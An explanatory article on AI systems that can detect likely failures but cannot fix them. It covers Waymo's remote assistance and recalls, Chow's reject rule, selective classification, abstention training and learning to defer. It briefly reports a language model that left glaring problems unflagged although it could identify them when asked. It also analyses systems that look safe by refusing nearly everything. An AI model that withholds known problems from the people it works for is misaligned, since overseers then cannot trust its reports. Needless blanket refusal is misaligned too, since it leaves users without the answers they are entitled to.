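# AI systems that can recognize what they do badly but cannot learn to do it better

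## What it means to detect a failure without being able to repair it

Some AI systems can detect that they are likely to get a case wrong but have no way to handle it correctly. This is common in machine learning because recognizing that an input is unlike the training data can be easier than handling it, and most systems stop learning once deployed. Someone then has to decide what to do about the hard cases. The system could decline them or pass them to a person, its developer could rule out in advance the tasks it does badly, or people could choose not to deploy it.

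Waymo's driverless taxis offer a small example. When a traffic light has no power, their software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the car may also ask Remote Assistance, people who advise cars from a distance, to confirm that it is safe to proceed. It then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from December 2025, describes these checks as a precaution dating from the company's early deployment.

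*Detection* is recognizing, before harm is done, that the system is likely to get a case wrong. When a Waymo car reaches a dark traffic signal, detection is whatever in its software marks the intersection as doubtful. Acting on the detection is a separate step, in which the car sends a request to Remote Assistance and stays put. *Repair* means changing the system so that it handles such cases correctly, which the car does not do. An answer from Remote Assistance only gets one car across one intersection. The lasting change came after a San Francisco power failure overwhelmed the staff with requests, when Waymo's engineers built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer of them.

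A system can detect a problem and still fail to act on it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model, found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified immediately when asked. A system can also flag a problem that doesn't exist. Waymo's filing notes that without an expert's review of each stop, no one can always be certain that a car that received help needed it.

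### Why repair may be unavailable

The most common obstacle to repair is that the system has stopped changing. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values set during training, and developers usually leave these alone after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the burdens of updating: training infrastructure, a fresh safety evaluation for every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network could already do. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) puts most emphasis on lost certification. Benchmark reports, integration tests and outside sign-offs apply to one particular set of weights, so developers can no longer rely on them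 after changing the weights. Fixed weights are therefore partly a safety measure, because a system that changed its weights after every mistake would soon be running on untested ones.

An agent with fixed weights can still learn some things by keeping notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule that it could look up the next time. With this memory, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 2.6 times what it was without it. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, the rate rose to 1.6 times. These gains are large, but they were measured on repeats of the same tasks, and the agent still never solved 62 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, even after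 receiving the right answer to each.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark built on an obscure board game, tracks a similar ability over time. In July 2026, models gained nothing measurable from practice. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models reached two or three more. The inability of language-model agents to learn during use is therefore a matter of degree, and it is changing.

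Even a developer who is free to retrain may lack examples. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that safety-critical events in driving are rare and involve so many variables that hardly any two are alike. Waymo reported a hundred million driverless miles in its December 2025 post. An event that occurs once in ten million miles would have appeared about ten times in that distance, perhaps at ten quite different intersections. News coverage suggests that expansion brings new situations faster than repeats of old ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 cities meeting circumstances for which they had no scripted response.

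Developers can simulate some of the missing examples. Waymo (2026) says that a video model with broad knowledge of the world lets it use its simulator, the Waymo World Model, to explore situations its fleet has never observed. This should help with events that developers think to simulate, but it is less clear how much it helps with events nobody has imagined. How much a system can learn from a simulated event also depends on how accurate the simulation is.

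Examples are of little use for training if no one knows the right answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, points out that developers tend to have plenty of labeled data (inputs paired with correct answers) during training but little or none for the conditions a system meets in use. For very capable systems, the shortage may be more fundamental. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led an alignment team at OpenAI, warned that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, as quoted in Transformer.

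A system's failure can be detectable even without the information needed to repair it. If a system gives two incompatible answers to the same question, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a more general version, unsupervised risk estimation, which tries to estimate a model's error rate on new data from the unlabeled inputs alone. This may work even when the new data are too unfamiliar for accurate predictions, because the method then only has to give a high error estimate.

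Finally, some errors are too harmful to learn from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour, which is tolerable only if the learner can make up for its errors later. A car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In the paper's simplest illustration, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because the agent can find out which action is which only by taking one.

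Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a mentor. At each step the agent may ask for help, the mentor demonstrates what to do, and the agent applies the lesson to similar situations. The researchers prove that over *T* steps, both the agent's regret (the reward it loses relative to the mentor) and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than *T*, so it asks less and less often. The proof depends on the agent retaining what the mentor shows it. Without retention, a system for which one case in a hundred is too hard will send about *T*/100 requests over *T* steps, however long it runs, and doubling the fleet will double the requests. Waymo's confirmation checks follow roughly this pattern until an engineer changes the software.

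How long an obstacle to repair lasts matters as much as what the obstacle is. Some obstacles last only while the system is in use. The developer may know exactly what to change, but a car in the middle of a trip has to manage with the software it has. Other faults remain until the developer issues an update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that such a recall means a software update, so the taxis stay in service. Until the update arrives, the cars still have a fault that the company knows about.

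Some faults have no known repair, and the banking tasks come close to an example. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier results in which the best models solved only about 40% of them even when given the necessary documents, so missing knowledge cannot have been the only problem. Better models may well turn such faults into ones that an update can fix, which is a reason to be careful about treating any restriction as permanent.

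### Detection by the system and by its overseers

At the dark traffic signal, the car's own software flags the problem before the car reaches the intersection, with time to stop. But a car that drives into a closed freeway lane without detecting a problem cannot report one, so people find the fault afterwards by comparing incidents. Hogan describes California regulators citing a series of incidents when they barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway driving nationwide after the ban.

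The possible responses to a failure depend on who detects it. A system that flags a problem with the case it is handling can decline that case or pass it on. A regulator who learns, for example, that self-driving cars mishandle one lane closure in fifty cannot predict which closures will go wrong or intervene when one does. The regulator can keep the cars away from all lane closures, take them off the road, or require the developer to repair the fault.

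Flags from individual cars can also serve as evidence for the overseers. Waymo's filing describes an alert, added after the blackout, that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Each request concerns one intersection, but a surge can show staff that signals are out across a wider area, which no single car could have established.

### The four responses and how to measure them

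*Abstention* means the system declines to answer or act on a particular case. *Escalation* means it passes the case to a person or another system to decide, as when Remote Assistance determines whether a car should cross. Both depend on the system itself detecting the failure.

The other two responses come earlier. In *capability restriction*, someone excludes a whole class of tasks or conditions in advance. Engineers of automated vehicles call what remains the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive. *Withholding* means not building or not deploying the system.

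A chatbot can simply decline a task, but declining is harder for a car already on the road. The nearest equivalent is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Every response also has a *fallback*, which is whatever happens to a case the system does not handle. A doctor may read the scan, or nothing may happen. Withholding a system from use has a fallback too. If no company deploys driverless taxis, passengers ride with human drivers, who also have crashes.

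Two quantities describe a system that leaves some cases alone. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles itself. *Selective risk* is its error rate among those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) sets this out formally with two functions. One, *f*, gives an answer for each input *x*. The other, *g*, equals 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. Coverage is then the average of *g* over all cases, E[*g*(X)]. If *ℓ* is the loss, equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Y is the correct answer, selective risk is

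E[*ℓ*(*f*(X), Y) · *g*(X)] / E[*g*(X)],

which is the share of all cases that the system both handles and gets wrong, divided by the share that it handles.

Suppose a system would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its developer adds a detector and tells the system to skip the cases the detector marks as most doubtful. The numbers below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

| Cases left alone | Errors among them | Coverage | Errors remaining | Selective risk |
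|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 200, chosen by a good detector | 80 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 400, chosen by a good detector | 90 | 60% | 10 | 1.7% |
| 200, chosen at random | 20 | 80% | 80 | 10% |

With a good detector, abstaining on a fifth of the cases removes four-fifths of the errors. Abstaining on another fifth removes only ten more errors. The random detector gives up just as much coverage but leaves selective risk unchanged, so abstention is only as useful as the detection behind it. A developer could make selective risk very low by having the system answer almost nothing, which is why *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes setting a minimum coverage and then minimizing the risk subject to it.

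Selective risk also excludes errors made by the fallback. In the second row, the system would have correctly decided 120 of the 200 cases it left alone. If the people who receive those 200 cases decide half of them wrongly, perhaps because the cases are hard for anyone, the total is 120 errors, compared with 100 without a detector, even though the selective risk is still 2.5%.

Both measures hold only for the mix of cases used to calculate them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use, and it can make both the system's answers and its failure detector less reliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy speech but is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. A detector that relied on that confidence would miss those errors.

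Much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the idea from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper lists distribution shift, in which a system meets data unlike its training data, as one of its five problems. It compares this to flying an airplane or looking after children for the first time, when a key and often rare skill is "to recognize our own ignorance". It says a system facing unfamiliar data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask people for help. Developers might also use an estimate of the system's performance on new data to adapt the model to that data. The paper says little about what the system should do in the meantime. It describes asking a person as a natural choice, but notes that in a complicated task it may be unclear what to ask,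 and in an urgent one there may be no time to wait for the answer.

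## The case for letting the system decline

When a system would probably get a case wrong, the simplest solution is to have it decline to answer. This requires no repair, and the answers the system does give are as useful as before. People rely on pocket calculators, which can only do arithmetic, because their answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper, describes a deliberately trivial language model that never learns anything and never states a falsehood. It answers using a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

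A system that learns from data can sometimes offer the same guarantee. Suppose a factory discards parts above some critical length, but the training data show only that parts up to 30 mm pass and parts from 32 mm fail. Every cutoff between 30 and 32 mm fits those data. A system that answers only when all of these cutoffs give the same result will pass anything up to 30 mm, fail anything from 32 mm and decline the rest. It will never be wrong, provided that there is one sharp cutoff and the training data contain no mistakes. In most real tasks, the same evidence can go with different answers, so an answer can at best be probably right, and whether the system should give one depends on how much harm errors and refusals would do.

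### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for a recognition system that may refuse. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *W*, a refusal costs *R* and a right answer costs nothing. Take a single case, and let *p* be the probability that the system's best guess is right. (The best guess is the most probable answer, since any other would be wrong more often.) If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Refusing costs *R* for certain. Answering is therefore cheaper when

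(1 − *p*)*W* < *R*,

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *R*/*W*.

The total loss is the sum of the losses in individual cases, and a decision about one case does not affect the others. Choosing the action with the lower loss in each case therefore minimizes the total.

If an error costs 20 and a refusal costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

| Chance of being right | Average cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Cheaper action |
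|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 1 | Answer |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | Refuse |
| 60% | 8 | 1 | Refuse |

A system might face 1,000 cases, with a 99% chance of being right on 700 of them, 90% on another 200 and 60% on the last 100. If it answers everything, it makes 67 errors on average, at a cost of 1,340. Refusing everything would cost only 1,000, so a system that always answers is worse than no system. If it follows Chow's rule, it answers the 700 easiest cases, makes 7 errors on average and refuses 300 times, which costs 440. The system is no better at the task, but it is now well worth having. It gives up 240 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones, which is a good exchange at these costs.

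The level of doubt at which the system should refuse depends only on the ratio of the penalty for refusing to the penalty for an error. If refusing carries no penalty, the system should refuse whenever there is any doubt. On a yes-or-no question, refusing stops being worthwhile once its penalty is half that of an error, because a coin flip would do no worse on average.

Some school exams apply the same reasoning by deducting points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes doing this for language models, with a confidence threshold *t* written into the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. This matches the example above, where a right answer is 1 better than refusing and an error is 19 worse. Under ordinary grading, a wrong answer and "I don't know"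 both earn 0, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", which gives developers who compete on them a reason to train models to guess. A model's guessing may therefore reflect how people grade it more than any inability to abstain.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the system has accurate probabilities, and the usual standard of accuracy is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other figure. Suppose a system reports 97% confidence on a hundred cases but is right on only 85 of them. Under the 95% rule it answers them all, and its 15 errors bring a total penalty of 300, whereas refusing them all would have brought a penalty of 100. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*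 (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category that the system can assign.

An inaccurate probability estimate does not always change the decision to answer or decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If a system answers only when its confidence is at least 95%, reporting 99.9% when the true probability is 96% makes no difference. An error matters only when it moves the estimate across the threshold, so small errors matter only near it.

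To decide when to decline, a system needs confidence that is higher on the cases it gets right than on the cases it gets wrong. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Language models can start out well calibrated and become less so with further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and less well after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they prefer. The paper explains that the pretraining objective penalizes miscalibration. If scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training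 tends to make that change. Reinforcement learning has other objectives and does not apply this correction.

The rule also assumes that every refusal carries the same penalty, but when a driverless car stops in traffic, the harm depends on where it stops. It treats cases as independent, so it does not allow for a fallback that becomes slower or worse as refusals accumulate. The penalty for a refusal also has to include the fallback's own mistakes. If a person decides the refused cases and is wrong 5% of the time, and each mistake carries a penalty of 20, those mistakes alone add an average of 20 × 5% = 1 to each refusal. The 95% threshold is then the point at which the system becomes as reliable as the person. Finally, probabilities that were accurate in testing may become inaccurate when conditions change, and a system has to decline when its probability of being right is low, which language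 models do not always do.

### Confidence thresholds and the risk-coverage curve

Developers rarely have the true probability for each case, so they use a confidence score. In selective classification, the system answers when the score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. For a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, the score is often the probability that the network assigns to its top category.

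A risk-coverage curve plots the coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold. The imaginary system above has a selective risk of 6.7% at full coverage, 3% at 90% coverage and 1% at 70%. A developer can move along the curve by changing the threshold and leaving the network's weights alone, so the same model can serve a quiz game at full coverage and a pharmacy at 70%. A better detector lowers the curve, so researchers often compare detectors by the area under it.

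Someone still has to choose the point on the curve, and developers cannot always weigh errors against refusals on one scale. A missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time, for example, have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't require assigning a loss to refusals. In one, the developer sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the highest coverage. In the other, described in the previous section, the developer sets a minimum coverage instead. They prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three. The system ranks cases by the loss it expects from answering, answers those below some cutoff and refuses those above it. The proof also covers a fixed classifier that is far from the best possible, so it applies to systems that nobody can repair.

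Although the rule has the same form, the cutoffs can differ a great deal. Suppose the developer of the imaginary system asks for as many answers as possible with an error rate of at most 5%. The system will answer all 900 cases on which it has at least a 90% chance of being right, and about half of those on which it has a 60% chance. Its error rate will be just under 5%. With the penalties used above, however, the total penalty is about 997, hardly less than for refusing everything. Being right 95% of the time on average is a much weaker requirement than having a 95% chance of being right on each case, because high accuracy on easy cases can offset errors on very doubtful ones. People who set a target error rate may not realize that it permits answers to such doubtful cases.

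### Why some systems learn a separate rejector

In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in *Learning with Rejection* that a threshold on a classifier's own score can make it refuse the wrong cases. In their simplest illustration, each input is a point on a line, and the classifier divides the line at a point θ. Its confidence is the input's distance from θ. The classifier should refuse every input below a second point, η, but a confidence threshold can only make it refuse a band centred on θ, and no such band covers everything below η.

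Suppose a clinic's fever test labels patients feverish above 38°C, with more confidence the further the reading is from 38. Readings below 34°C usually come from a badly placed thermometer and are poor evidence of the patient's temperature. With a confidence threshold, the test would decline to classify a patient at 37.9°C but confidently classify one at 33°C as free of fever. The clinic needs a separate rule to discard very low readings.

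This is consistent with the proof by Franc and colleagues, because their ranking uses the true expected loss of each case. A classifier's score is only an estimate of that loss, so it may rank the cases in the wrong order.

Cortes and colleagues train a predictor, which gives the answers, together with a rejector, which decides which ones to withhold. During training, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty *c* below one half. They tested the method on seven public data sets, with *c* at 0.25, against an established method that uses a confidence threshold. The separate rejector gave a lower average penalty on six of the seven, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The contrast was clearest on a data set called "skin". When both methods refused 5% of cases, the error rate on the rest was 13.5% with the confidence threshold and 3% with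 the learned rejector.

Training both functions together changes the answers as well as the refusals, so it does not suit a system whose weights cannot change. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) describes a rejector trained for a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The model edited sentences from Wikipedia articles so that they made sense outside the article. The researchers judged 2,000 of its edits by hand, found 11% unacceptable, and used these judgments to train the rejector, a second model, to recognize bad edits. The rejector lowered the error rate to 5.1% while the system still handled 90.6% of the sentences. The best alternative they tried, a classifier with standard training, reached that error rate only when the system handled about 64% of the sentences.

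Even a perfect rejector could have released at most about 94% of the edits, because only 89% were acceptable and acceptable edits had to make up 95% of those released (0.89/0.95 ≈ 0.94). The same limit applies to any system that abstains. If a system is right on half its cases, it can be 95% accurate on at most about 53% of them.

The experiment also shows why detecting mistakes can take less work than correcting them. To train the rejector, the researchers only had to mark each edit as acceptable or not, without writing a better one. But those marks describe one model's mistakes, so if the developer replaces the model, someone has to judge a new set of edits.

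### Refusing nearly everything

On "liver", one of the seven data sets that Cortes and colleagues used, the learned rejector refused 98% of cases. The system was wrong on only 0.3% of the few it answered, the lowest error rate in the experiment. Its average loss was 0.248 per case, practically the same as the 0.25 it would have incurred by refusing every case. The older method refused about 40% of cases and did slightly better, with an average loss of 0.236.

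Critics of abstention have this kind of result in mind when they object that a system can appear safe by refusing nearly everything, and they are right about many of the measures in use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical language models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives a right answer to just under 5%, against 72% for the second. A developer could reduce the share of all questions answered wrongly even by withholding answers at random.

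Which model is better to use as it stands depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. If each refusal carries a penalty of 1 and each error a penalty of 20, the total over a thousand questions is 960 for the first model and 1,800 for the second, so the first model, which is extremely cautious, is preferable. If the penalty for an error is only 5, the totals are about 953 and 600. The second model becomes the better choice when the penalty for an error is below about 9. A system that refuses nearly everything may therefore be behaving correctly, but it is also doing very little, since a total of 960 is only 4% lower than the penalty for having no system.

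A model that answers only 5% of questions and is right 99% of the time is not necessarily better at recognizing its own errors than one that answers more questions and is right less often. The second model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models only at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

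### Training language models to abstain

There are two main ways to make a language model abstain. In selective answering, the model always produces an answer, and a separate confidence estimator determines whether the user sees it. In abstention training, the model learns when to reply "I don't know". Classifiers can also learn to abstain. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes methods that add refusal as a possible label, so the classifier refuses when that label scores highest.

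Published results suggested that abstention training was the more reliable way to reduce falsehoods, and Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why. They had three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) answer factual questions from memory, using the Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA datasets. Their main example of abstention training was TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that in its standard form gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They measured the share of questions each TruthRL model answered, then set the threshold for selective answering so that the original model answered the same share.

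At equal coverage, a method can have fewer errors for only two reasons. Either the model produces fewer wrong answers, or the method withholds more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones. Let *N* be the number of questions, *c* the coverage and *r*₀ the original model's error rate when it answers everything. The original model makes *r*₀*N* errors. Training removes some by correcting answers, though it may also spoil answers that were right. Abstaining removes others by withholding them. Dividing the errors that remain by the *cN* questions answered gives the selective risk:

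*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

*A* is answering ability, the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by *cN*. *D* is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The formula is exact. The good detector in the previous section withheld 200 of 1,000 cases and caught 80 of the 100 errors. In that example, *r*₀ is 10%, *c* is 80%, *A* is zero and *D* is 40%, so the formula gives 12.5% − 0 − 10%, or 2.5%, as before. If training also corrected 16 of the remaining answers and spoiled none, *A* would be 2% and the risk would fall to 0.5%.

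The researchers compared three confidence estimators with TruthRL. The simplest uses the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. The second shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". The third, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers to the same question and measures how widely their meanings vary. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

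| Method | Distinguishing ability (*D*) | Answering ability (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective answering, word probabilities | 59.47% | about 0 |
| Selective answering, self-assessment | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Selective answering, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

Abstention training looks much better than a weak uncertainty estimator at choosing which answers to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, mainly because its training had improved the answers. Learning to abstain added little that a good external estimator could not provide.

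If better answers account for the advantage, a developer can train a model purely for accuracy and add a confidence estimator afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. At equal coverage, the combination had an average error rate 8.1 percentage points below R-Tuning and 9.4 points below UCPO, two other methods of abstention training. It won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL and was ahead by 1.5 points on average, but that lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models.

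A more practical advantage of selective answering is that its coverage is easy to adjust. The researchers retrained TruthRL with the reward for abstaining set at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. By Chow's reasoning, a model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. But in eight of the nine combinations, coverage changed by less than five percentage points across the three settings. Someone who needs the 95% rule for one use and a 75% rule for another could get both from selective answering by changing the threshold, but could not easily get both from abstention training, even by retraining.

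These experiments covered fairly small models and short factual questions, and the researchers leave larger models and agents to future work. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the type of question. It can also be used to check a developer's claim that a new model has learned to recognize its limits, since the new model may simply know more.

### When repair damages detection

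The same experiments show a risk for developers who can repair their systems. Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but it often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This loss was mostly modest in the two Qwen models but substantial in Llama, particularly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

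In some cases, accuracy training made the model more accurate overall but made the answers that reached the user less reliable. When Llama answered about 74% of the TriviaQA questions, selected using semantic entropy, 7.1% of its answers were wrong before the training and 9.7% afterwards. With the probe, which Zhang and colleagues refitted after the training, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.0%.

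The better answers usually outweighed the weaker signals. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and estimator. Still, a developer who updates a model and keeps the old threshold cannot assume that abstention works as well as before. Unlike a system that never changes, an updated one needs its detector tested, and perhaps refitted, after every repair, which adds work to each update.

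### Unequal refusals

A lower error rate overall can hide a higher one for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text, then gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five. They also tracked the group on which each classifier had been least accurate when it answered every case.

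On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, letting the classifier decline half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Every group gained, but the gap widened. On three other data sets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to identify hair colour, it fell. Within that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

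The X-ray data, in which the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), show how this can happen. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It will then tend to miss the fluid in patients without one, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated. A confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first, so it does little about errors that the classifier makes confidently.

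In their mathematical account, Jones and colleagues define the margin of an answer as the system's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold of τ, the system gives right answers where the margin is at least τ and wrong answers where it is at most −τ, and it abstains in between. They prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and harms one whose accuracy starts below 50%.

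Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the system is right on 60% of cases. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers a third of the cases and is right on 68% of them. In a second group, where it starts at 40%, it also answers a third of the cases but is right on only 32% of them. If the first group is much larger than the second, average accuracy will clearly improve.

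Refusal rates, like accuracy, can differ between groups. A group that the system refuses more often depends more on the fallback, which may be slower or may not exist. Jones and colleagues measured coverage for each group, but they leave the drawbacks of abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to later research.

Training new classifiers to minimize the error in whichever group was doing worst made accuracy at full coverage much more equal. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on every data set, about as fast as if the system had abstained without regard to group. This training needs data that label each example by group, which hospitals or companies may not have.

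More importantly, a hospital that has bought a fixed system cannot use this remedy, because it requires changing the system. The hospital can, however, measure accuracy separately for scans with and without a chest tube before it chooses a threshold, using patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed. If accuracy on patients who have fluid but no tube falls as the threshold rises, raising it further will only make matters worse for them. The hospital would do better not to use the system on scans without a tube.

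## The case for handing hard cases to someone else

If a hospital stops using its system on scans without a chest tube, doctors still have to read those scans. With escalation, unlike a bare refusal, somebody handles the case. Escalation can also produce fewer errors than either party would make alone. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 scans show a tube and 300 do not. The system is right on 98% of the scans with a tube and 70% of those without, while a radiologist is right on 94% of both. Alone, the system makes 104 errors and the radiologist makes 60. If the system reads the scans with a tube and the radiologist reads the rest, they make 32 errors, nearly half as many as the radiologist alone, even though the system is the weaker reader overall.

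Researchers call the problem of dividing cases this way *learning to defer*, and they call the recipient of a case the expert, even when it is a larger model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested the approach on small photographs of animals and vehicles that crowdworkers had labeled. They simulated an average crowdworker, who was right on 95.2% of the photographs. A neural network that could either answer or defer to this simulated crowdworker answered 52% of the photographs itself and was right on 99.2% of those. Together, the network and the simulated crowdworker were right on 96.3% of all the photographs.

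For the total to reach 96.3%, the simulated person must have been right on about 93% of the photographs that the network handed over, and would have been right on about 97% of those it kept. The photographs that were hard for the network were therefore somewhat hard for people too. The team beat the person because the network took over easy photographs on which people occasionally make mistakes. This improvement depended on a good rule for dividing the photographs, since a simpler method, which estimated the confidence of the network and the person separately and chose the higher, reached only 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

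### When to hand a case over

Take a single case. Let *p* be the probability that the system would get it right and *q* the probability that the expert would. A wrong answer costs *W*, whoever gives it, and asking the expert costs *c*. If the system keeps the case, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it hands the case over, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*W* + *c*. Handing over is therefore better when

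(1 − *q*)*W* + *c* < (1 − *p*)*W*,

which rearranges to

*q* − *p* > *c*/*W*.

A system should hand a case to an expert only when the expert is enough of an improvement to justify asking. If an error is 20 times as bad as having to ask, the expert must be at least five percentage points more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that when asking has no downside, the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right.

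Chow's rule decides whether to refuse a case using only the probability that the system is right, because it gives every refusal the same penalty. Mao describes abstention as the special case of deferral in which there is one expert and deferring always carries the same penalty. The difference between abstaining and deferring matters when the expert is good at some hard cases and bad at others.

Suppose a post office has a system that reads handwritten addresses and can pass an envelope to a clerk. A misdirected letter costs 20, and the clerk's time costs 1 per envelope. The clerk misreads 5% of the envelopes passed on, so the average cost of passing one on is 20 × 5% + 1 = 2. Under Chow's rule, with 2 as the penalty for refusing, the system should keep any envelope it has more than a 90% chance of reading correctly.

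| Envelope | System right | Clerk right | Loss if kept | Loss if passed on | Chow's rule | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handwriting | 99% | 99% | 0.2 | 1.2 | Keep | Keep |
| Unusual but clear handwriting | 92% | 99% | 1.6 | 1.2 | Keep | Pass on |
| Water damage | 60% | 50% | 8 | 11 | Pass on | Keep |

Chow's rule gets two of the three envelopes wrong. It sends the water-damaged one to the clerk because the system has low confidence in its reading. The clerk would do worse, since the system can at least match the surviving letters against a list of addresses. The rule also lets the system keep the envelope with unusual handwriting because the system is fairly confident, although the clerk would do better by enough to justify asking.

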